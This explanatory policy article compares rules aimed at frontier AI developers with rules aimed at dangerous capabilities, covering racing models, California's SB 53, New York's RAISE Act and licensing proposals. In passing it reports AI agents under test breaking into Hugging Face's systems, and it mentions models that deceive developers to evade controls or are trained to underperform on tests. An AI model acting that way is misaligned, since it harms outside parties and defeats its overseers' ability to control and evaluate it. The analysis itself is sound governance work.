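# Restraining AI developers who take unsafe risks: rules for companies compared with rules for dangerous capabilities

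## Why developers take risks that others bear

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A government that thinks one of these companies is taking unsafe risks can act on the company itself, for example by requiring a licence, making it pay for harm, limiting its computing power or negotiating an agreement with it. The government can also write rules against specific AI capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. The two approaches differ in whom they cover, how early they apply and what officials must measure.

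Frontier developers are companies that train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level. Several US laws define frontier models as those that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. The number of operations is called training compute and is measured in FLOP. A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm. A safety framework is a developer's own written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) placed Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and of SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, but added that the lead might not last because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

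AI developers have a lot of money at stake. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value at more than $1 trillion. Shareholders and staff keep most of what a company gains by releasing a better model first. If the model then helps a criminal shut down a hospital network, much of the loss falls on people who are neither shareholders nor customers. The same is true if it breaks into someone else's systems, as AI agents under test at OpenAI did to Hugging Face in July 2026. Economists call such a loss a negative externality.

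Developers do bear some of the cost through lawsuits and lost customers. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks*, objects that the prospectus covers harms only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. The company's legal form slightly weakens this objection. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. But this duty does not specify how much weight outsiders' interests get, and it does not bind Anthropic's rivals.

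### An illustrative example

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be "careful", which means finishing the safety tests and fixing any problems found, or "fast", which means skipping some tests to release sooner. The figures below are invented and are in billions of dollars. Each developer that goes fast adds a 1% chance of an accident that costs outsiders $600 billion, which is an expected harm of $6 billion.

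| | A's profit | B's profit | Expected harm to outsiders | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| A fast, B careful | 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A careful, B fast | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Both fast | 4 | 4 | 12 | −4 |

If B is careful, A earns 8 by going fast and 5 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 4 by going fast and 2 by being careful. A therefore goes fast whatever it expects of B, and B reasons the same way. They end up with 4 each, less than if both had been careful, and neither gains a lead. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of AI dangers, describes the same trap, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer while their relative positions stay much the same. The column for outsiders plays no part in either decision, so both developers would still go fast if the harm were ten times greater.

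A large enough fine can deter developers from going fast. Going fast is worth an extra $3 billion to a developer whose rival is careful and an extra $2 billion to one whose rival is fast. Being careful is therefore the better choice in both cases only if the expected fine, meaning its size times the chance of having to pay it, is above $3 billion. An expected fine between $2 billion and $3 billion stops only one of the two developers. For example, a $5 billion fine that regulators manage to impose half the time amounts to an expected $2.5 billion, so it would stop only one of them.

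Making developers pay for the harm they cause is a stronger deterrent if they can pay in full, because the expected cost is then 6. But a company with only $100 billion faces an expected bill of 1 (1% of 100), and both developers go fast again. This could happen in practice. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident.

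A permit requirement works before any harm occurs. If officials must approve each release and approve only models that have passed the full tests, a developer that skips tests has nothing to sell, so both developers choose "careful", regardless of how much money they have. But the officials must be able to tell a careful developer from a fast one, and they may hold back products that would have benefited people. The table leaves out that benefit. If each fast release brought outsiders more than $6 billion of extra value, outsiders would also be better off with fast releases.

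A and B might prefer an agreement to be careful, since each earns 5 when both are careful and 4 when both race. But each could then gain 3 by breaking the agreement, so it needs a way to detect cheating and a penalty above 3. Neither developer will hold back alone. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for developers to slow the frontier so that safety research could catch up. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as saying that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. An agreement also depends on racing being worse for the developers than being careful. If each earned 6 when both raced, they would have no reason to sign, and outsiders would still face an expected loss of 12.

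### What the racing models add

Real races have more than two competitors, and the competitors know something about each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions make a team less likely to win. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing.

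Take the case where no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. On the other side, the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss cancel out when

s = μ / (e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity mean less safety. A higher μ, which makes skill count for more relative to corner-cutting, means more.

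Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases where each team knows its own capability and where every team knows everyone's. With e = 1 and μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The paper's main result is that more competitors usually make the race more dangerous and that teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, though its percentages are no guide to the real world. But when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams lower the danger, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely wins a crowded race. When enmity and μ are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. Teams in the model cut corners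 even though a disaster leaves every team with nothing. Any harm to outsiders would be in addition to the teams' own losses.

The 2013 model's finding about information counts against having developers disclose more, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a different answer with a model in which two firms can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate, and when the leading firm's capability is above it, both firms run a risk of a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The firms race if the risk is low and slow down without any government telling them to if it is high. In between, either outcome is possible. Slowing down is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress until release, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The teams in the 2013 model choose once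 and cannot respond, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Companies that release several models a year look more like firms that can respond, which favours disclosure.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count only their own lost profits. The economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms took any of society's losses into account, which is the argument for making developers pay for those losses.

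Evidence on how people behave in such races is thin. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half. Unsafe moves paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. They predicted beforehand that a higher maximum would make people more careful and that people's general willingness to take risks would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In a later, exploratory analysis of 338 participants, people chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had, and tended to choose it when they were behind. The players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment did not test how people treat risks to outsiders.

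Competition does not always increase risk. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems among the factors that can change the result. In the two-developer example, if customers paid at least $3 billion more for a carefully tested model, developers would have the same incentive to test carefully as they would under a fine. But customers may not pay extra for safety that protects strangers.

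### What a rule can target

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) is an early statement of the policy problem, written by a group that included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It describes the need to keep innovation from imposing "excessive negative externalities on society" and identifies three difficulties. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, during training or after release. Determined users can get around safeguards, the measures that stop them from reaching a capability the model has. And models spread through open release, imitation or theft. The paper calls self-regulation a useful first step but argues that governments would have to set standards, require reports and enforce compliance, perhaps through licences. Toner and Fist, summarising a series of expert workshops later that year, shared much of the concern but warned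 that powerful incumbents might capture the regulator.

A rule can apply to the company, the model, the computing power, the capability or the use. Whether a company-based rule applies depends on the company's revenue, spending or kind of work. Company accounts are fairly easy to check, and such a rule can cover work the public never sees, but it may not cover a small company with a dangerous model.

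Rules on the model usually rely on a threshold of training compute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that compute is attractive because developers can estimate it before training starts and regulators can verify it. But compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and better algorithms may produce dangerous models below the threshold. Whether the present thresholds still work is disputed. A fixed threshold also encourages people to stay just under it. Toner and Fist point to the US rule that banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones.

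A rule can target computing power itself by regulating those who sell chips or run data centres. A light rule would make cloud providers check the identity of very large customers. Toner and Fist thought a heavy rule might push developers towards scattered or less advanced chips, which officials would find much harder to track.

Rules on capability come closest to the harm, but nobody can measure what a model can do until it has been trained, and good tests are hard to write. Rules on use apply even later. The EU's AI Act, for instance, prohibits AI systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people. Anderljung and colleagues doubted that rules for sensitive sectors would be enough for frontier models, because criminals and hostile governments, whom no sector regulator supervises, could misuse the models.

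A developer-targeted rule applies to a company because of its size or activity, regardless of what its models have been shown to do. California's SB 53, which requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, is an example. Limits on training compute and chips are also developer-targeted, since they apply before anyone has found a danger. A capability-targeted rule applies because a model can do a specified dangerous thing, or because someone uses it to do that thing. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, included a capability-based definition, which covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. But there was no good measure of capability, so the order's interim test for who had to report was 10^26 operations of training compute, with a lower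 threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

Whether a rule of either kind changes what a developer does depends on five questions:

1. Whom does it cover? If a rule holds A to "careful" and leaves B free, B earns 8, A earns 2, and outsiders still face an expected loss of 6.
2. When does it take effect? It may apply before training, before release, or only after someone has suffered harm.
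3. What must officials measure? Revenue is simple to establish, training compute somewhat less so, and a model's ability to help make a pathogen much harder.
4. How can a developer evade it? It might split a training run, move abroad, keep a model in-house or train it to do badly on the tests.
5. What happens on a breach? In the example, the penalty times the chance of paying it has to come to more than $3 billion before both developers slow down.

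## California's SB 53 and other laws on the largest developers

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes a detailed case for rules that target developers. It proposes that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company based on how much the company spends on AI, and should then cover all of the company's risky activities. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published the paper, which Dean Ball co-wrote before he joined the White House's science and technology office.

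Some of those activities have little to do with any one model. A foreign government might steal a developer's poorly guarded algorithm and use it to train powerful models of its own. A disloyal employee might sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a very capable AI agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Officials who checked each model separately could miss the danger.

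A rule on models also has to define a "new model", because releasing one usually triggers a duty to test or disclose. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a strict definition would require paperwork for every small change, while a loose one would miss some large changes. A rule on the company can avoid this problem by requiring the developer to report at regular intervals on any dangerous capabilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or running.

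Ball and Ramakrishnan also give an argument against capability-targeted rules. If a law applies only once a developer has found that its model is dangerous, the developer has a reason not to check. Governments and the public depend on developers for much of what they know about the newest models, so such a law could leave them knowing less than they do now. The paper does not rule out extra duties for a developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous capabilities, but it advises caution in drafting them.

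A capability-targeted rule could avoid part of this objection if someone other than the developer tested the models. Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that Congress should have CAISI, the US Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models (since renamed, and now abbreviated CAISSI), write a capability-based definition of "frontier model" and update it regularly. But testers would need access to a model before they could tell whether the definition covered it. They would therefore need another way to choose which companies' models to test, and size or spending is an obvious one.

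Rules on how AI is used can easily cover too much. Until March 2025, Texas legislators considered a bill, HB 1709, that would have made companies write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that materially affected someone's access to a job or to services such as banking. As Ball and Ramakrishnan read the bill, a company that advertised a job on social media might have had to assess the platform's algorithm, because the algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Rules on use also do little about a model that deceives its users, because those users would struggle to notice the deception.

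The paper compares AI developers to banks. A safe financial product can become risky overnight if the bank's own processes fail, so US regulators supervise many financial companies themselves. Drug regulators, by contrast, approve individual products, because a pill does not usually become more dangerous through anything the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. The comparison with banks suits a model that a developer runs on its own servers, where it can monitor users and change the safeguards. It suits open-weight models less well, because anyone can download their parameters, and the developer's later conduct makes little difference to copies people already have.

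Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a trigger that would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. Because planned spending counts, the law would apply to a company before it had finished training anything. The $1 billion figure is only an illustration, and legislators could count spending on computing power instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on what covered companies should have to do. The options they list range from disclosure, through risk plans, a chief risk officer and independent auditors, to supervision as close as that of nuclear power plants, which need an operating licence for each site.

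### Objections to rules based on size

Small companies may build dangerous models too. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that rules for the largest developers may no longer be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely. They also admit that they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure from attack.

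Capabilities can spread quickly because copying is cheaper than inventing. Maldonado points to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one and gets much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the companies at the frontier will still create risks of their own and that society will still need to understand the most advanced systems. This is a good reason to have a rule for large developers, but the rule does not stop anyone else. Its value therefore depends on how far behind the other developers are. Officials who learn of a capability from the leading developer have only until others match it to prepare, whether that takes two years or three months.

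Companies could also game a spending threshold. A developer that plans to spend $1.2 billion on AI research could record $300 million of it as ordinary product engineering, which would put it $100 million below the threshold. It could also divide the work among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that evasion would be easy to spot because only five to ten US firms are at the frontier. This answer is stronger for subsidiaries than for bookkeeping, because the sample wording covers research aimed at general abilities that match or exceed those of a typical person, and a company's lawyers could argue for a long time about which engineers are doing that.

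A more basic problem is that a rule can identify the right companies without specifying which risks they may not take. A spending threshold does not determine how much help with a pathogen is too much, or how sure a developer must be that an AI agent cannot escape a test. Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave such questions to whoever writes the duties, and California's legislators mostly left them to the developers.

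### What SB 53 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

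| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Must write, publish and follow one |
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date and intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played |
| Critical safety incidents | Must report | Must report |
| Risks from using its models internally | No regular report | Summary to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
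| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Maximum fine under SB 53 | None | $1 million per violation |

The revenue test also counts the revenue of affiliates, meaning any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it, so a developer cannot avoid the test by moving its sales to a sister company. But a start-up that raises several billion dollars, trains a frontier model and sells nothing has only the lighter duties, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would cover it in full. The lighter duties also have little force, because SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

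SB 53 also mixes company and model tests by requiring a large developer's safety framework to cover only its frontier models. If the developer distils a dangerous small model from a big one and trains it with fewer than 10^26 operations, the framework need not cover the small model. Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote that a mixed law like this might be a sensible intermediate step towards one based wholly on the company.

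In its safety framework, a large frontier developer must describe its approach to ten subjects. These include how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it reviews those measures before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, protection against theft, and the danger that a model used inside the company will get around human oversight. The developer must review the framework at least once a year.

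SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of a few specified things, such as giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evading the control of its developer or user. So although SB 53 covers companies based on their size, much of what they have to write about depends on dangerous capabilities. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model through each step of an attack on a power grid, the attack would probably fall outside this part of the definition. The July 2025 version of the bill was broader and included a model's capacity to assist in a cyberattack.

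A developer must publish a **transparency report** no later than the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. It can include the information in a system card, which many developers already publish about new models. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must explain what sort of information it removed and keep the original for five years. The state does not have to approve the report, so SB 53 does not delay a release.

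**Incident reports.** Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, as well as theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model if someone dies or is injured as a result. Developers must report an incident that harmed nobody only if a model deceived them to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

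SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager about a breach of the law or a substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to a dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously, and send anyone who reports one monthly updates on the company's response. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

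Only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. A large developer can be fined if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. A false statement is not a breach if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic took in every 16 minutes in the first half of 2026. Fines would pass the $3 billion needed to deter both racing developers in the earlier example only after more than 3,000 violations, each certain to bring the maximum fine.

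### When a developer's own framework is weak

SB 53 requires a company to do what it has promised. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), in its September analysis of the bill, described this as a very light-touch approach that "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A company breaks the law if its framework leaves out one of the ten required subjects, but not if it covers all ten badly.

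Suppose developer A promises not to release a model until outside experts have confirmed that it gives no real help in making a pathogen. Developer B promises only that managers will consider biological risk before each release. A then releases a model that only its own staff have tested. B's managers discuss the risk for ten minutes and release a similar model. Although A was more careful, it has broken SB 53 and B has not.

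This gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises. A developer can also weaken a promise later, because SB 53 requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days but does not require it to wait before acting on the new version. A could therefore drop its promise about outside experts on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish its reasons three weeks later. It would still have to avoid misleading anyone about its framework in the meantime.

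The principle still has advantages. When legislators passed SB 53, the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, but according to the law's findings, not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Before SB 53, a developer could stop publishing its framework. Now it must keep publishing one, follow it and publicly explain any important change, so journalists, investors and rival companies can compare it with others. A company would also struggle to argue that a promise it wrote itself was impossible to keep. And the law can start to work before officials settle difficult technical questions.

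Whether it is enough to make developers follow their own safety frameworks depends on why they take risks. If a company has sensible standards but sometimes neglects them under pressure to release, making it follow them could help a great deal. But if a company thinks a risk is worth taking because most of the harm would fall on outsiders, it can write that judgment into its framework and still comply with the law.

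### The bill Newsom vetoed

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to write a detailed safety plan before training, to have a means of shutting the model down, and to have an outside auditor examine their safeguards before release. It would have barred them from releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules.

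SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. As Ball and Ramakrishnan explain, it would have created or spelled out a duty to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, and let the attorney general seek damages from developers that breached it. This would have changed the result for developer B, because a court could have asked whether ten minutes' discussion was reasonable, regardless of B's own plan. But developers could not have been sure in advance what a court would consider reasonable for such a new technology.

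Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed that California needed enforceable rules and should not wait for a catastrophe. But he thought the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and said that a workable law had to keep pace with the technology. He also objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a risky setting.

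SB 53 does not resolve the objection about smaller models. It keeps SB 1047's compute threshold and adds a revenue test, and the legislature acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law. But developers have much less to lose under SB 53 if the state has set the thresholds wrongly. A company covered unnecessarily has to write some documents, whereas SB 1047 might have required it to hold back a product.

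The evidence Newsom wanted came from a working group he set up after the veto, which published its report in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to put the group's recommendations into law. In July, the Assembly committee proposed adding annual outside audits from 2030. By September, legislators had removed the audits to answer opponents' concerns. They had also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier draft would have allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a covered developer. Under the final law, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

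Anthropic supported SB 53, while two technology trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that more modest ones resembling existing industry practice became law. Such laws can make less careful companies match their rivals' precautions, but they will do less about a risk that the whole industry accepts.

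### New York, Illinois and the question of audits

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's design but set shorter deadlines and larger fines. The comparison below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* and on CSIS.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
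| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Annual from 2028 |
| Regular filings on who owns the company | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and New York amended it in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The original version covered models trained with at least $100 million of computing power, as well as models distilled from larger ones. Maldonado explains that the amendments removed both provisions and adopted California's definition. Companies that operate in both states now have one test to apply, but New York has given up a rule aimed at distillation, a cheap way of copying models that makes size thresholds unreliable. The RAISE Act also lets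 officials write more detailed rules, which might supply some of the detail that California leaves to developers, depending on how far that power extends.

Requiring developers to file ownership details makes it harder for them to stay below the revenue threshold by hiding their connections with other companies. The 72-hour deadline is useful if an incident is still going on, because an escaped AI agent can do a lot in the 15 days that California usually allows. California's 24-hour rule applies only where there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so it would not cover an attack that threatened only data or money.

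Illinois has gone furthest by requiring audits. Legislators in California and New York considered compulsory outside checks but dropped them, and CSIS describes fierce opposition in New York. Without an audit, officials must rely on the company, its employees or the victims of an accident to tell them that a developer has ignored its framework. An auditor can check internal test results to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised. But developer B, whose framework is weak, would pass an audit that only checked whether it followed that framework. Auditors would also have to judge whether the framework's promises were adequate.

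An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Illinois has not created a licensing system for auditors. Two California bills introduced in 2025 addressed this problem. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, proposed that AI auditors register with the state and follow rules to keep them independent of the companies they audit. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it, proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits for injury or damage.

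SB 813 would therefore reward caution, whereas SB 53 punishes broken promises. A legal defence could be worth far more to a developer than avoiding a $1 million fine. But if several bodies compete to certify models, developers will be tempted to choose the most lenient one. The defence would also leave victims worse off if a certified model harmed them. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported in early October 2026 that Newsom had signed two bills to strengthen AI safeguards, but did not name them.

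All of these state laws could lose much of their force if Congress overrides them, as several federal bills propose.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* called it the first suit by a state over such attacks. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Its first page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

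SB 53's reporting rules fit the attack badly. Nobody has reported a death or injury from the attack, so it would not count as a loss of control under the incident definition. Nor has anyone reported the 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage that make a catastrophe. OpenAI would have had to report the attack only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and thereby shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each part of that test. The July 2025 draft also covered a loss of control that damaged property or cost someone money. Hugging Face would have had a much stronger claim to be a victim of a reportable incident under that wording.

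Bonta could still argue under SB 53 that OpenAI broke its own framework or made false statements about it, but winning would bring only fines. In this case he wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The older laws also let him argue that OpenAI's testing was unsafe, whatever its framework said. These are probably among the reasons he chose the older laws. Complying with SB 53 would not protect OpenAI from such a claim, because SB 53 leaves a developer's duties under other laws in place. A breach of SB 53 could also support part of a case under the unfair-competition law, which covers unlawful business practices.

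OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. The state's allegations were unproven when Bonta filed the complaint. If Bonta wins, the court's order would bind only OpenAI, although other developers might change their practices to avoid a similar suit.

Bonta's investigation began before the suit. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) said that his office was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. Outsiders will find that compliance hard to judge because, although they can read the frameworks and transparency reports, SB 53 exempts incident reports and whistleblowers' reports from the state's public-records law. The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must each publish an anonymised summary every year from 2027.

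## Licensing: the MONITOR Act and competing bills

Under SB 53, a developer can release a model as soon as it has published the required documents. A licensing law would require the developer to show officials that the model was safe enough and wait for their approval, so it could not release the model if they did not reply.

Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 March and government testers are still working on it on 1 June. SB 53 would let the developer release the model on 1 March. A law that required testing but set a three-month deadline would let the developer release it on 1 June, with the tests unfinished. A licensing law would make the developer wait until officials approved the model, even if that took until December. If officials had only the power to block releases, the developer could release the model on 1 March unless they had already found a reason to stop it.

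These rules give different results when nobody is sure how dangerous a model is. In the earlier example of two racing developers, a hasty release carried a 1% chance of an accident costing outsiders $600 billion. If officials could block only models that would probably cause a disaster, they would have to allow this release, because 99 times out of 100 nothing would go wrong. If the developer had to show that the chance of disaster was below 0.1%, it would not get a licence.

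Licensing also avoids one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's objections to capability-targeted rules, that they discourage developers from looking for dangers because finding one brings extra duties. A developer that did not look would have no evidence to give officials when it applied. But officials would still need some test of size, spending or computing power to decide who must apply. A licensing law can therefore combine the two approaches, with a developer-targeted duty to apply and a licensing decision based on what the model can do.

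### From the 2023 proposals to the MONITOR Act

Anderljung and colleagues suggested licences in 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed them in a legislative framework the same year. According to Blumenthal's office, companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants.

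Lawmakers then shifted from licensing towards disclosure. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the focus on transparency in three state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047. Hawley and Blumenthal also became more tentative about licences. Their later Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have required a detailed recommendation to Congress within 360 days on how to oversee advanced AI. MIRI, a research institute that considers superintelligence a threat to everyone on Earth, wrote in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that licensing was one of several options the recommendation could include.

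The AI incidents of summer 2026 revived demands for government approval. On 16 September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media wrote to Senate leaders, asking for compulsory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government rather than AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI, 2026).

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, took a similar position in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), which supported placing independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that a law should require all of them to have monitors. In October he blamed the weakness of voluntary promises on the profit motive and a "collective action problem", according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Developers A and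 B faced the same collective action problem.

### What the MONITOR Act would require

Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced AI models, under which a developer would need approval before releasing one. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would establish the system of evaluations. Independent verification organizations, private bodies that audit developers or test their models, would carry out the evaluations. Hashim and colleagues add that the bill would in effect formalise the Trump administration's existing approach to releases.

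This arrangement lets the government decide who gets a licence without running every test itself. But like the auditors in Illinois, private testers may be reluctant to disappoint the companies whose business they want. Requiring official approval helps somewhat, because a lenient report does not guarantee a licence, but officials who cannot repeat any of the tests will struggle to tell a lenient report from a good one.

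Any licensing law also has to settle how much evidence is enough. Suppose a model must refuse dangerous biology requests at least 999 times in 1,000. It would have to pass about 3,000 independent tests without a failure for officials to be 95% confident that it meets the rule. The tests would also have to resemble what a determined criminal would try. A criminal who made 5,000 attempts would be very likely to succeed at least once against a model that failed one time in 1,000, so officials would probably also want to know how the developer spots and bans such users.

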